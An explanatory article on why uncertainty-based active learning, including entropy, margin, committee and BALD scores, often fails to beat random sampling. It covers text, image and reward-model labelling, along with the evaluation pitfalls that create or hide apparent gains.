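# Why uncertainty-based selection of outputs for review often fails to beat random sampling

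## What is uncertainty-based selection, and why should it beat random sampling?

Uncertainty-based selection is a way to choose which items people label when they cannot label them all. A model scores every unlabelled item, and people label those whose predictions are least certain. The method is a form of active learning, a branch of machine learning in which a model is trained in rounds and chooses the items people label next. Settles (2009), in *Active Learning Literature Survey*, counts work from 1988 among the first examples of active learning.

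Suppose a company has collected 100,000 answers from a chatbot, and its reviewer has time to check 1,000. The reviewer marks each answer as acceptable or not, and those verdicts train a classifier to judge the other 99,000. The simplest way to pick the 1,000 is random sampling, which gives every answer the same chance of being picked. Uncertainty-based selection instead picks answers the classifier is unsure about, because the classifier learns little from verdicts it could already predict. Under certain conditions, this method provably beats random sampling by a very large margin, but experiments have often failed to find the expected gain.

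### Working through the pool

The reviewer first labels a small random set from the pool of unlabelled answers, say 100, because the classifier needs some labels before its scores mean anything. The company trains the classifier on those 100 verdicts and runs it over the remaining 99,900 answers. A formula turns the classifier's output on each answer into one number, the acquisition score, and a program sorts the pool by score. The reviewer labels the top 100, the company retrains the classifier on all 200 verdicts, and the cycle repeats. After nine of these rounds, the reviewer has used the full budget of 1,000 labels.

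Most experiments simulate this loop on data that already have labels. Lowell, Lipton and Wallace (2018), in *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning*, hid the labels of several text datasets and revealed each label only when the method picked its item. For text classification, they set aside a random 20% of each dataset for testing, made the rest the pool, and drew a random 2.5% as the starting set. They ran everything ten times with different starting sets. Gal, Islam and Ghahramani (2017), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning with Image Data*, worked on a smaller scale, starting with 20 images of handwritten digits and adding ten per round for 100 rounds.

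Selecting from a pool limits the method to items that actually occur. Settles describes a 1992 experiment in which Baum and Lang had a neural network generate handwritten characters for people to label. Many of the images contained no recognisable symbol.

### The acquisition scores

Suppose the model gives label y of item x the probability p(y | x), and call its most probable label ŷ₁ and the runner-up ŷ₂. The three common forms of uncertainty sampling, which need only this one model, are:

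- Least confidence: 1 − p(ŷ₁ | x), highest first.
- Margin: p(ŷ₁ | x) − p(ŷ₂ | x), smallest first.
- Entropy: H = − Σ p(y | x) log₂ p(y | x), summed over all labels y, highest first.

Entropy measures, in bits, how spread out the probabilities are. It is 0 when one label has probability 1 and largest when all labels are equally likely.

The formulas can rank answers differently when there are more than two labels. Suppose the labels are "acceptable", "wrong" and "rude", and the classifier gives one answer the probabilities 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and another 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Margin ranks the first answer higher because its top two probabilities are closer (a gap of 0 against 0.1). Least confidence ranks the second higher (0.6 against 0.5), and so does entropy (1.57 bits against 1). Ko (2016) notes in the lecture slides *Active Learning* that margin ignores much of the distribution when there are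 many labels. With two labels the formulas agree, because all three rank the item whose probability is nearest 0.5 first.

One model's probabilities do not reveal whether another model, trained on the same labels, would have given different ones. Query by committee addresses this by training several models that all fit the labels so far and choosing the items on which they disagree most. Lowell and colleagues used ten members, each trained on its own random resample of the labelled data; Settles reports good results with as few as two or three. Settles gives two measures of disagreement. If C members vote and V(y) of them choose label y, the vote entropy is

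− Σ (V(y)/C) log₂ (V(y)/C).

This measure discards the strength of each vote. Two members at 0.51 and 0.49 count as fully opposed, although they nearly agree. The other measure keeps the probabilities. It compares each member's prediction p_m with the committee's average prediction q, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another, and averages over the members:

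(1/C) Σ_m Σ_y p_m(y | x) log₂ [ p_m(y | x) / q(y | x) ].

Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, reached a score of the same kind from a different starting point. They wanted the item whose label would, on average, most reduce the uncertainty about the model's parameters. Calculating that directly means updating the model once for every candidate item and every possible label, which comes to 200,000 updates for 100,000 answers with two verdicts each. Houlsby and colleagues showed that the same quantity equals a difference between two entropies of the predicted label, which needs no trial updates at all:

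BALD(x) = H[average prediction] − average of H[each parameter setting's prediction].

BALD stands for Bayesian active learning by disagreement. Its score is high when the average prediction is uncertain but each plausible setting of the parameters gives a confident prediction, which can happen only if those predictions disagree. For a committee whose members count equally, BALD equals the Kullback–Leibler measure, as expanding the logarithm shows. In practice, the two differ in where the committee comes from. Gal and colleagues obtained one from a single network by dropout, switching off a random part of the network at each pass and treating every pass as a sample of the parameters.

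### Reward models and preference comparisons

The same scores apply when people compare outputs instead of grading them. Chatbot developers commonly train on such comparisons because it is easier to say which of two answers is better than to write down what makes an answer good. They train a reward model on human judgements to score outputs, then use its scores to train another model. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023), the practical benefits of this two-step design are that developers can use ordinary supervised learning for the reward model and evaluate it on its own.

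Each label here is a preference comparison, a record of which of two responses to a prompt a person prefers. The Bradley–Terry rule, a standard model of paired comparisons, links these labels to the scores. If the reward model gives response A the reward r(A) and response B the reward r(B), then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73, and a lead of 2.2 gives 0.90. Adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change these probabilities, because the formula uses only the difference between rewards. Houlsby and colleagues used a similar formula, with a normal curve in place of the logistic one, and showed that learning preferences then reduces to classifying pairs, so their BALD score needs no new method to handle comparisons.

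For a reward model, least confidence, margin and entropy all select the pairs whose rewards are closest together. Better selection would be valuable because labeling is slow. Gleave and Irving (2022) estimate in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* that 100,000 comparisons would take over four years of full-time work, assuming five minutes each. At that rate, 1,000 comparisons would take about two working weeks.

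### Ignorance and noise

Two responses can receive equal rewards because the model has seen too little to separate them, or because people are split over them. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, distinguish epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge and can be reduced with more information, from aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the outcome and cannot be reduced that way. They compare a coin flip with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili may give even odds in both cases, but a dictionary settles only the second question.

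Suppose a committee of reward models compares two pairs of responses. On pair A, every member gives the first response a 0.5 probability of being better. On pair B, half the members give it 0.9 and the other half 0.1, which correspond to reward gaps of 2.2 in opposite directions. The committee's average prediction is 0.5 on both pairs, with an entropy of 1 bit, so uncertainty sampling based on that average ranks the pairs equally.

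BALD subtracts the members' average entropy from the entropy of their averaged prediction, which is 1 bit for both pairs. On pair A each member's entropy is also 1 bit, so the score is 1 − 1 = 0. On pair B each member's entropy is only 0.47 bits, because 0.9 and 0.1 are fairly confident predictions, so the score is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. Pair B scores higher because either label would count against half the committee, whereas a label on pair A would not favour any member over another. Gleave and Irving used a simpler measure of disagreement, the variance of the members' probabilities, which is 0 for pair A and 0.16 for pair B.

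Houlsby and colleagues argue against choosing by entropy alone. In their toy problems, that rule keeps choosing items near the decision boundary or in noisy regions, however many labels it has already collected there. BALD avoids this if disagreement within the committee reflects what the labels leave uncertain. If the members all err in the same direction, they will not disagree, even where more labels would help.

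The distinction between the two kinds of uncertainty also depends on the set-up. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show two classes that overlap when each item is described by one feature but separate cleanly when a second is added. Similarly, reviewers who see only the chatbot's answer may disagree about whether it is acceptable. Showing them the customer's question too may resolve the disagreement, but collecting more labels without the question would not.

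### The case for large gains

The classic argument is about finding a threshold on a line. Suppose answer lengths are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the reviewer rejects every answer longer than some limit and accepts the rest. The company does not know the limit and wants to find it to within 0.01.

Binary search starts with an answer of length 0.5. If the reviewer rejects it, the limit lies below 0.5, so longer answers need no label and the next query is at 0.25. Each label halves the range in which the limit can lie, and after seven labels that range is 1/128 wide, or about 0.008. Random sampling needs on the order of 100 labels to cover the line at a spacing of 0.01, and most of them add no information about the limit. Once 20 random labels have narrowed the limit to about a tenth of the line, nine out of ten further labels land where the verdict already follows from earlier ones.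 The advantage of binary search grows with the precision required. To reach 0.001, it needs ten labels, while random sampling needs on the order of 1,000.

Binary search is pure uncertainty-based selection. The committee consists of all the limits that fit the verdicts so far, and the midpoint is the item on which they split evenly. In general, the number of labels needed to reach an error rate of ε is proportional to 1/ε for random sampling and to log(1/ε) for binary search. Settles cites a 1997 proof by Freund and colleagues that query by committee achieves the same kind of reduction in labels for a wider range of classifiers.

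These proofs rely on three assumptions. First, the labels contain no noise. If the true limit is 0.3 and the reviewer mistakenly accepts the answer of length 0.5, every later query falls above 0.5, and the search ends at least 0.2 away from the truth with no sign of the error. Second, some model of the kind in use fits the truth perfectly. If the reviewer rejects very short answers as well as long ones, no single limit describes the verdicts, and binary search will find one boundary and miss the other. Third, the learner chooses one item at a time and updates after each answer. *BatchBALD* (2019), a paper on choosing several items together, points out that BALD was originally meant for single items with immediate retraining, while applications to neural networks usually take a group of top-scoring items per round because retraining is slow.

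Even when all of this holds, there can be no gain. Dasgupta's *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning* places the items on a circle and lets the classifier be any straight line across it. Suppose every item is positive except those in one arc that holds 1% of them. That arc could be any of a hundred separate arcs, and a positive label in one rules out only that one. A 50% chance of finding the right arc takes labels in about 50 of them, whatever the method of selection. When the positive and negative regions are of similar size, a few random labels find an item of each kind, and binary search then finds the boundaries. The saving therefore depends on where the true boundaries lie, which nobody knows at the start. A reviewer looking for a fault that affects 1% of answers, in a cluster nobody has located, has the same problem as someone searching for the small arc.

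Early experiments found the expected advantage over random sampling. Settles trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about baseball from posts about hockey. After 30 labels, its accuracy was 0.810 with uncertainty sampling and 0.730 with random sampling. Gal and colleagues needed 835 labelled images of digits to bring the test error down to 5% when they chose images at random, but 295 when they chose by least confidence, 335 with BALD and 355 with entropy. With a fourth score, the average standard deviation of the predicted probabilities, they needed 695, which is only a little better than random sampling. Both tasks are easy conditions for uncertainty-based selection because people rarely disagree about which sport a post covers or which digit an image shows, so labels can remove almost all of the model's uncertainty.

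### What counts as beating random sampling

In this literature, a selection method beats random sampling if it gives the model higher accuracy on ordinary test data with the same number of labels. Ordinary test data is a random sample of the items the model will be used on, kept out of the selection process. Researchers plot accuracy against the number of labels for both methods, and Settles calls a method superior if its curve lies above the other at most or all points. The comparison of 295 digits with 835 instead shows how many labels each method needs to reach a fixed accuracy.

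Choosing answers to label so that the classifier improves is easy to confuse with two related aims. One is to have the reviewer catch as many bad answers as possible. Uncertain answers may well include more bad ones than a random sample would, whether or not labelling them improves the classifier. The other is to learn about the model's parameters, which is what BALD aims to do. *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (2023) argues that this can differ from improving predictions, because BALD ignores which inputs the model will have to judge. An item may reveal much about parameters that hardly affect the answers customers receive.

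A random sample of 1,000 answers also represents all 100,000, which a selected set does not. If the reviewer finds 50 bad answers in the random sample, the company can conclude that about 5% of all its answers are bad, give or take 1.4 percentage points. If the reviewer finds 300 bad answers among the 1,000 most doubtful, the company can't use that figure to estimate how many of the rest are bad. Lowell and colleagues stress that selection also creates a problem for training, because a selected set no longer has the same distribution as the test data, and standard supervised learning assumes that the two match.

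Random sampling also needs no computation to choose answers. The loop above runs the classifier over nearly 100,000 answers nine times, which is close to 900,000 predictions. A committee of ten would make ten times as many predictions and require training 90 models. The reviewer also has to wait for each round to finish, whereas ten reviewers with a random list could start at the same time. Gleave and Irving reduced the computation by scoring only 16 randomly drawn comparisons for each label.

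## How often has it failed to beat random sampling?

In two large studies of text classification, methods for choosing what to label failed to beat random sampling in 39% of the results in one study and 52% in the other. The difference was usually small in either direction, often less than one percentage point. Selection has done better at classifying images and at finding names in text. Benchmarks published since 2025 cover many more tasks and also show gains on some and losses on others.

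### Counting wins in text classification

Lowell and colleagues measured how dependable the gain is with three text classifiers: a support vector machine, which works from word frequencies, and two neural networks, a convolutional network and an LSTM. The four datasets held sentences from film reviews, statements that are either subjective or objective, questions on six kinds of subject (TREC), and customer reviews of products. Each classifier chose its own training data by entropy, by committee or by BALD, though the support vector machine could not use BALD because it has no dropout. The researchers compared the resulting accuracy with that of random sampling when 10% and 20% of the pool had labels.

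This makes 24 combinations of classifier, dataset and training-set size. In 18 of them (75%), at least one selection method beat random sampling. But a team starting a new project has to pick one method before it sees any results. Lowell and colleagues therefore also counted each method separately, and found that the methods beat random sampling in 39 of 64 results (60.9%).

The 75% is the share of cases in which at least one method beat random sampling, and the 60.9% is how often a method fixed in advance would have done so. Trying more methods raises the 75% figure even if none of them works. If each method independently had a 50% chance of beating random sampling, at least one of three would win seven times in eight, and at least one of two would win three times in four, so about 20 of the 24 combinations would have a winner. Real methods often pick the same items, so their wins overlap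 and the figure expected from chance is somewhat lower. Even so, 18 out of 24 is weak evidence that selection helps.

The published accuracies also allow a count by dataset:

| Dataset | Results above random | Average difference from random, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 6 of 16 | −0.1 |
| Subjective or objective | 16 of 16 | +0.7 |
| TREC questions | 7 of 16 | −0.5 |
| Customer reviews | 10 of 16 | +0.2 |
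| All four | 39 of 64 | +0.1 |

Without the subjectivity dataset, selection won 23 of 48 comparisons. In 25 of the 39 total wins, the lead was under one point, and a lead of 0.1 could easily disappear with ten different starting samples. Plain entropy won 17 of its 24 comparisons, while the committee won 12 of 24.

The largest loss and the largest gain came from the same classifier on the same dataset. With 10% of the TREC pool labelled, about 480 questions, the convolutional network reached 62.8% accuracy on data selected by committee and 70.9% on random data. At 20% of the pool, it reached 73.7% with the committee's data and 76.1% with random data. With BALD, it reached 79.8% at that size, 3.7 points above random sampling. Both methods select for disagreement, and a team could not have known from their definitions which one to use.

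Lowell and colleagues found a steadier gain in named-entity recognition, where a model marks the names of people, places and organisations in a text. They measured performance by F1, which combines the share of marked names that are correct with the share of true names that the model finds. When a model chose its own data, it scored higher than with random sampling in all 16 results, by 0.3 to 1.7 points.

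### Leaving selection switched on

Some labelling tools let a team keep active learning running all the time. In *On the Fragility of Active Learners for Text Classification*, Ghose and Nguyen (2024) tested whether it does harm rarely enough to justify this. They combined seven classifier set-ups with random sampling and four selection methods, at two batch sizes, on five datasets of film reviews, news articles, medical abstracts and encyclopedia entries. This gave 350 configurations, each with three trials. Every run started from a pool of 20,000 texts and stopped at 5,000 labels.

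Selection did worse than random sampling in 51.82% of the measurements, and on average it lowered the F1 score by 0.74%. When it did at least as well, the average gain was 0.89%. These are relative changes, so a fall of 0.74% from a score of 80 is about 0.6 points.

Only one of the four methods, margin, is uncertainty sampling in the strict sense. The other three are newer and select items whose predictions differ from those of similar items, or items unlike those already labelled. Margin, which dates from 2001, had the best record. It fell below random sampling in 38.45% of the measurements and was slightly worse on average (−0.25%), whereas the worst of the newer methods fell below it in 70.12%. The overall figure of 52% therefore makes uncertainty sampling look worse than it was.

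The classifier mattered more than the selection method. Six of the seven set-ups turned each text into a fixed list of numbers and trained a simple classifier on those numbers. In these, selection did worse than random sampling between 47% and 64% of the time. In the seventh, the researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model pretrained on general text, on the labelled items. There, selection did worse than random sampling only 7.71% of the time and improved on it by 1.01% on average. Ghose and Nguyen weight all set-ups equally because they assume a practitioner is equally likely to meet any of them. The RoBERTa result is more relevant to a team that would fine-tune a pretrained model anyway, though it comes from a single model.

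Gains also came late. Averaged over the seven set-ups, margin was about 0.6% behind random sampling at 1,000 labels and about 0.5% ahead at 5,000. At 1,000 labels, where careful selection matters most, margin trailed in five of the seven set-ups.

### Image classification

The gains have been larger with images. Gashi, Deng and Elezi (2024), in *Deep Active Learning*, compared random sampling with five selection methods on four standard collections of photographs. They gave every method the same starting images and training settings, and averaged five trials. Entropy beat random sampling on all four collections, by about 3 points on CIFAR-10, which has ten categories, over 7 on Caltech-101 and over 4 on Caltech-256. On CIFAR-10, entropy reached 89.19% accuracy with 8,000 labeled images, a third fewer than the 12,000 random sampling needed to reach 89.13%.

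None of the more elaborate methods was reliably better than entropy, and some were no better than random sampling. One of them trains part of the network to predict the network's error on each image and selects the images with the highest predicted error. It nearly matched entropy on CIFAR-10 but ended almost one point below random sampling on Caltech-256.

The choice between simple uncertainty formulas also mattered. With 10,000 labels on CIFAR-10, entropy reached 90.89% accuracy, while least confidence reached 87.85%, about the same as random sampling at 87.63%. On handwritten digits, Gal and colleagues had found that least confidence did better than entropy.

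Entropy sampling also took longer to beat random sampling on harder datasets. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, it was about one point behind at the first comparison and further behind at the next, and it was clearly ahead only after about 12,000 labels. On Caltech-256, random sampling beat every other method in the fourth and fifth rounds.

*A Comparative Survey of Deep Active Learning* (2022) reports that entropy beat random sampling on CIFAR-10, by 87.8% to 86.8%. On Tiny ImageNet, a harder set with 200 categories, entropy lost by 33.5% to 35.4%, and least confidence also lost. The image results therefore favour entropy, but they don't make it a safe choice for a new collection.

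### Clear successes

*Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Natural Language Processing* (Siddhant and Lipton, 2018) provides the strongest evidence for selection in text. It covers sentence classification, named-entity recognition and semantic role labelling, which marks who did what to whom in a sentence. Each run began with a random 2% of the data and added 2% per round until half the data was labelled. The active methods beat random sampling in all of the more than 40 experiments, each repeated three times. BALD usually did better than classic uncertainty sampling, though sometimes only slightly.

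Siddhant and Lipton also guarded against two common sources of false gains. They tuned the models' settings on the small starting set, as a real project would have to, rather than on the full labelled data. For the two tagging tasks, they measured the budget in words because an annotator must tag every word. If they had counted sentences, a method that preferred long ones would have received more labels for the same budget.

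In named-entity recognition, their models reached 98–99% of the performance of full training with 20% of the data labelled, while random sampling needed 50% for a comparable score. This result is much stronger than the gains of 0.3 to 1.7 points that Lowell and colleagues report for the same task, but the difference is smaller than it looks. Once a model is nearly as good as it will get, each further label adds very little, so random sampling needs many labels to make up a small deficit.

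In Lowell and colleagues' experiments on one news dataset, a neural network scored 87.4 with a random 10% of the pool labeled and 89.1 with a random 20%. With 10% chosen by BALD, it scored 88.0. That lead of 0.6 points is about a third of the 1.7 points gained by doubling the random sample, so random sampling would have needed up to about a third more labels to catch up. A team with a fixed budget would notice little difference in the finished model, but BALD could save it substantial work if it had to reach a fixed score.

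The two studies disagree more sharply about sentence classification, where Siddhant and Lipton found gains throughout and Lowell and colleagues did not. Lipton co-wrote both papers, and the set-ups were similar. Lowell and colleagues traced much of an early discrepancy to the choice of pretrained word vectors used to initialize the networks. A similarly small choice could change the result on a new task.

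Selection may also help when the items of interest are rare. In *Active Learning for BERT*, Ein-Dor, Halfon and colleagues (2020) tested BERT, another pretrained language model, on two-way text classification with very small labelling budgets and often lopsided data. They found that active learning can improve the model, especially when the first labelled examples come from a keyword search for the rarer class. The search supplies examples of that class, which a random start often lacks. A reviewer looking for a fault that affects 1% of chatbot answers could start the same way, if the fault involves words that can be searched for.

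### What newer benchmarks add

*Survey of Active Learning Hyperparameters* (Gonsior, Rieß and colleagues, 2025) summarises several earlier comparisons of active learning with random sampling. In a 2013 study by Evans and colleagues on four datasets, random sampling beat most strategies in 89% of the experiments. In 2018, Yang and Loog concluded from 47 datasets that active learning did not consistently outperform random sampling. When Lu and colleagues repeated a large benchmark in 2023, more than half of the strategies showed no significant advantage over random sampling.

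Gonsior and colleagues then ran a much larger test, with 92 classification datasets of between 100 and 20,000 items, three kinds of classifier, six batch sizes and 28 implementations of selection strategies. They used 100 different combinations of starting labels and test data for each dataset, which made over 4.6 million combinations of all these settings. Only the margin-based strategies ranked above random sampling overall. Entropy, least confidence and a committee method came close behind margin but below random sampling. On most datasets the strategies differed by less than 1%, and none did well on all of them.

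The ranking is biased against slow methods. Gonsior and colleagues stopped any strategy that took more than five minutes per round and scored missing results as zero, so a low rank can reflect slow or faulty software. Margin's lead over entropy may also come partly from implementation, since the two formulas agree on datasets with two labels and any difference there must come from the code. They found that implementation can affect performance more than the choice of strategy.

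Studies of particular fields since then have reached mixed results:

- **Materials science.** *When Active Learning Fails* (2025) covers the prediction of formation energy, the energy change when a compound forms from its elements. For two types of model based on decision trees, random sampling did as well as or better than choosing the materials on which a committee disagreed most.
- **Medical scans.** *Finally Outshining the Random Baseline* (2026) introduces a modified form of entropy sampling for 3D images that beats random sampling on average over 24 settings. Its strongest rival was a random sampler that takes 66% of its image patches from the foreground, where the structures of interest lie. That sampler still won about 20% of the comparisons.
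- **Tables and photographs.** In the experiments of *Gradient-Discrepancy Acquisition for Pool-Based Active Learning* (2026), random sampling trailed on one tabular dataset even after most other methods had levelled off. On the STL-10 photographs, all methods stayed close together.

The medical result is a reason to be careful when interpreting a win over random sampling. If a team already knows roughly where the useful items are, it can build that knowledge into the random draw with little effort, and a selection method then has to beat a stronger baseline.

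Random sampling is still some way from the best possible choice. *BoSS* (2026) tests an oracle, a selector that uses the hidden labels to find which candidate batch would help most. This is possible only in simulation. On ImageNet, a large photograph collection, with a pretrained image model called DINOv2, the best existing method beat random sampling, but the oracle's improvement over random sampling was about twice as large. Existing methods therefore missed better choices on that task.

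The newer benchmarks thus give teams more reason to use margin, but less reason to expect any method to work everywhere. Teams can reasonably expect a simple score to gain a point or less over random sampling in text classification and perhaps a few points on images, with a real chance of a loss on either. They have no established way to predict whether they will see a gain or a loss. Comparing selected data with random data early on requires extra labels and can give the wrong answer. On CIFAR-100, a team that compared them at 2,000 labels would have abandoned entropy, which was clearly ahead of random sampling by the end.

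## Can the way an experiment is run create or hide an advantage?

Researchers have tested the same selection methods on the same photographs and reached opposite conclusions. *Effective Evaluation of Deep Active Learning on Image Classification Tasks* (Beck, Sivasubramanian and colleagues, 2021) reports that on most of its datasets, selection needed only a quarter to a half as many labels as random sampling to reach the same accuracy. *Towards Robust and Reproducible Active Learning Using Neural Networks* (Munjal, Hayat and colleagues, 2020) reports that no method did significantly better than random sampling. Both groups used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, so the disagreement comes largely from how they ran their experiments. Too few repeats, a badly trained classifier or an incomplete count of costs can make selection look better than it is, and some of these faults can also hide a real gain.

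### Too few runs

Chance affects every run of an active-learning experiment through the items in the starting set, the network's initial weights and the order of the training data. Researchers control these with a random seed, a number that fixes all the random choices, and repeat the experiment with several seeds. In *A Cross-Domain Benchmark for Active Learning*, Werner, Burchert and colleagues (2024) measured how many repeats are enough. They ran margin sampling 100 times on a tabular dataset called Splice, and on average it beat random sampling. They then drew random sets of 3, 5 or 50 of those runs, treating each set as a published experiment. With three or five runs, some sets put margin sampling below random sampling and others put it well above. With 50 runs, every set came close to the average of all 100.

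Werner and colleagues also ranked the methods twice, each time using three runs picked at random from 50. On Splice, entropy had an average rank of 11.0 in the first draw (1 is best) and random sampling had 7.7, so a paper based on those runs would have reported that entropy failed. In the second draw, entropy had 6.7 and random sampling had 9.3. All 50 runs together gave 6.8 and 9.4, so the first draw hid a real gain. Werner and colleagues could determine the number of repeats for eight earlier benchmarks, and they list seven with five or fewer. Some results in preference training also rest on three seeds.

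Three runs of each method are too few, as a rough calculation shows. Munjal and colleagues trained 25 models for each method, using five starting sets and five sets of initial weights, and found that accuracy had a standard deviation of 1 to 2.5 points. If the standard deviation is 2 points, the difference between two averages of three runs has a standard error of 2 × √(2/3), or about 1.6 points, so a measured lead could easily be off by 3 points in either direction. With 50 runs of each method, the standard error falls to 0.4 points. Detecting a true gain of one point 80% of the time, at the usual 5% significance level, would take about 63 runs of each method.

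The seeds also affect which selection method comes out ahead. *Randomness is the Root of All Evil* (Ji, Kaestner and colleagues, 2023) compared entropy with BADGE, which picks items likely to change the model a lot and in different ways. On CIFAR-10, BADGE clearly won with one set of initial weights, but entropy was slightly ahead with two others. Ji and colleagues recommend giving every method the same seeds, so that a lucky starting set helps all of them.

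### Too few test items

More runs do not help if the test set is too small. Suppose a classifier trained on randomly chosen verdicts judges 70% of chatbot answers correctly, and one trained on selected verdicts judges 72% correctly. If the company tests each classifier on its own random sample of answers, the number needed in each sample is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

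where p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level and 0.84 to 80% power, the chance of detecting a difference that really exists. This gives 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.2016) / 0.0004, or about 8,000 answers per classifier. Halving the gap to one point roughly quadruples the number.

With only 1,000 test answers per classifier, the standard error of the difference is about 2 points, as large as the gain. The test would detect the gain only about 17% of the time, and the better classifier would score lower in about 16% of tests. A lead would have to be at least about 4 points to be statistically significant, so any significant win would show at least twice the true gain.

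Scoring both classifiers on the same answers takes far fewer labels, because only answers that exactly one of them judges correctly affect the comparison. If those make up 10% of the test set (6% where only the better classifier is right and 4% where only the other is), about 1,960 answers are enough. That is still nearly twice the 1,000 labels the company could afford for training. A team with a small budget usually can't tell from its own data whether selection has helped by a point or two, and has to rely on experiments run elsewhere.

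### Picking the winner afterwards

Noise is more likely to create a false advantage when researchers test many methods and highlight the best. Munjal and colleagues compared seven selection methods with random sampling. Suppose all seven were as good as random sampling, each average came from three runs, and the standard deviation between runs was again 2 points. If their errors were independent, the best of the seven would look about 1.6 points better than random sampling on average.

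In one experiment on CIFAR-100, Munjal and colleagues changed only the size of the validation set, the labelled images they used to decide which version of a trained network to keep. With 40% of the data labelled, random sampling was the most accurate method when the validation set held 2% of the images, an entropy method was the most accurate at 5%, and a method called VAAL was the most accurate at 10%. Researchers who tested only one of these sizes could have concluded that any of the three methods was best, depending on the size they chose.

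Lowell and colleagues point out that a team has to choose its method in advance. The original papers on these methods give little help with that choice. Werner and colleagues tested 11 methods, and all except BALD had been introduced as the new state of the art. When they ranked the methods on the datasets in normal form, two of the 11 came below random sampling, one of them narrowly.

As a remedy, Lüth, Bungert and colleagues (2023) suggest in *Navigating the Pitfalls of Active Learning Evaluation* that researchers choose and configure their methods on development datasets, then test them unchanged on separate "roll-out" datasets. Their own study used three datasets for development and two for roll-out.

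### A badly trained classifier

An advantage can also come from training the classifier badly. Munjal and colleagues noticed that the accuracies two papers reported for random sampling differed by 13% under the same conditions, with 20% of CIFAR-10 labelled. A selection method may beat the lower figure only because the classifier behind that figure was poorly trained.

To test this, they had VAAL choose images, kept those choices fixed and changed only how they trained the classifier. VAAL uses a separate network to pick images that look unlike the labelled ones. They tried two optimisers, the procedures that adjust a network's weights during training. One was stochastic gradient descent (SGD), and the other was Adam, which adapts its step sizes. They also tried each one with and without regularisation, which discourages a network from memorising its training data. Their regularisation trained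 the network on randomly altered copies of the images and averaged its weights from several points in training. The accuracies below are for 20% of CIFAR-10 labelled, averaged over five runs:

| Training | Random sampling | VAAL | VAAL's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 74.1 | 75.7 | +1.6 |
| SGD | 80.1 | 79.6 | −0.5 |
| Adam, regularised | 86.7 | 86.6 | −0.1 |
| SGD, regularised | 84.8 | 84.9 | +0.1 |

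The 1.6-point lead appears only in the first row, where both classifiers perform worst. Better training with the same number of labels added up to 12.6 points, far more than VAAL's best lead.

A poorly tuned random baseline can make a selection method look better than it is. VAAL's published accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 75.99% with 40% of the data labelled. Munjal and colleagues' random baseline reached 77.29% with half as many labels, and 86.18% once they added regularisation. Lüth and colleagues found that a simple tuning procedure lifted their random baseline above the originally reported results of several recent methods on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

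Good training does not always remove the advantage, though. Beck and colleagues used SGD and data augmentation (altered copies of the training images) for every method, and most methods passed 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with about 13,000 labels. BADGE lost its consistent lead over entropy, but selection still beat random sampling. Random sampling needed 1.8 to 2 times as many labels as selection on CIFAR-10, but only 1.3 times as many on CIFAR-100, which has a tenth as many images per category. The saving on CIFAR-10 also shrank when they removed images from each category.

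Part of the disagreement between Beck and colleagues and Munjal and colleagues may come from what each group measured. Beck's group counted the labels each method needed, while Munjal's group compared accuracy at fixed budgets. In the regularised runs by Munjal's group, going from 15,000 to 20,000 random images raised accuracy by only 1.4 points. A half-point lead there would be hard to separate from noise, yet it would save about 1,800 labels, or around an eighth. That is too small to account for the twofold savings that Beck's group reports.

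Other comparisons are closer to Munjal and colleagues' result. *An Empirical Study on the Efficacy of Deep Active Learning* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022) tested 19 methods under uniform conditions and found that most methods that train only on labelled data could not beat random sampling. *Parting with Illusions about Deep Active Learning* (Mittal, Tatarchenko and colleagues, 2019) reports that selection barely beat random sampling and was sensitive to changes such as data augmentation.

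Both groups also found that selection helped much more when combined with semi-supervised learning, which trains on the unlabelled items as well. Semi-supervised learning also performs well without selection. Munjal and colleagues cite 94.71% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 8% of the images labelled, whereas their regularised random baseline reached 79.86% with 10%. A team with a large pool of unlabelled answers should therefore also compare selection with semi-supervised learning alone.

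The choice of datasets can also hide an advantage. Most benchmarks use datasets whose categories are equally common, while real data is often imbalanced. Lüth and colleagues, as quoted by Werner and colleagues, conclude that gains are generally larger on imbalanced datasets. However, when Munjal and colleagues made some categories of CIFAR-100 much rarer than others, random sampling led in the first two rounds and an entropy-based method overtook it only in the last.

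### Labels spent on tuning

Selection methods have settings, such as how many candidates to score before each round. Lüth and colleagues describe a "validation paradox" in which a team that wants to find the best method or setting for a new task has to label a separate set of items for each one it tries, using up the labels that selection was supposed to save. Random sampling avoids this because a team can reuse one random set for every classifier it tries.

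In *Does Deep Active Learning Work in the Wild?* (2023), Ren, Lahrichi and colleagues tested how 11 methods perform when the best setting is unknown. They used eight problems that involve predicting numbers, such as the noise from an aircraft wing section or the drag on a yacht hull. They varied only the pool ratio, the number of candidates scored for each one labelled, from 2 to 64. Each run began with 80 labels and added 40 per round for 50 rounds, and they repeated every combination five times. Eight of the 11 methods did worse than random sampling in some cases, and no method had a single ratio that was best on all eight problems.

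Trying all six ratios on a new problem could take 12,000 labels instead of 2,000. Ren and colleagues therefore also tested each method with a single ratio, the one that had won on the most problems. This usually gave a lower error than the average over all ratios, but many methods still did worse than random sampling. Even this test favored the methods, because the ratio had been picked using the same eight problems.

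The three methods that never did worse than random sampling all favour items far from those already labelled. One of them ignores the model's predictions, and another combines this distance with disagreement within a committee, which on its own sometimes did worse than random sampling. Ren and colleagues studied problems with few input variables and changed only one setting, so their results may not carry over to text. A real project would have to choose other settings too, which could make selection even less reliable.

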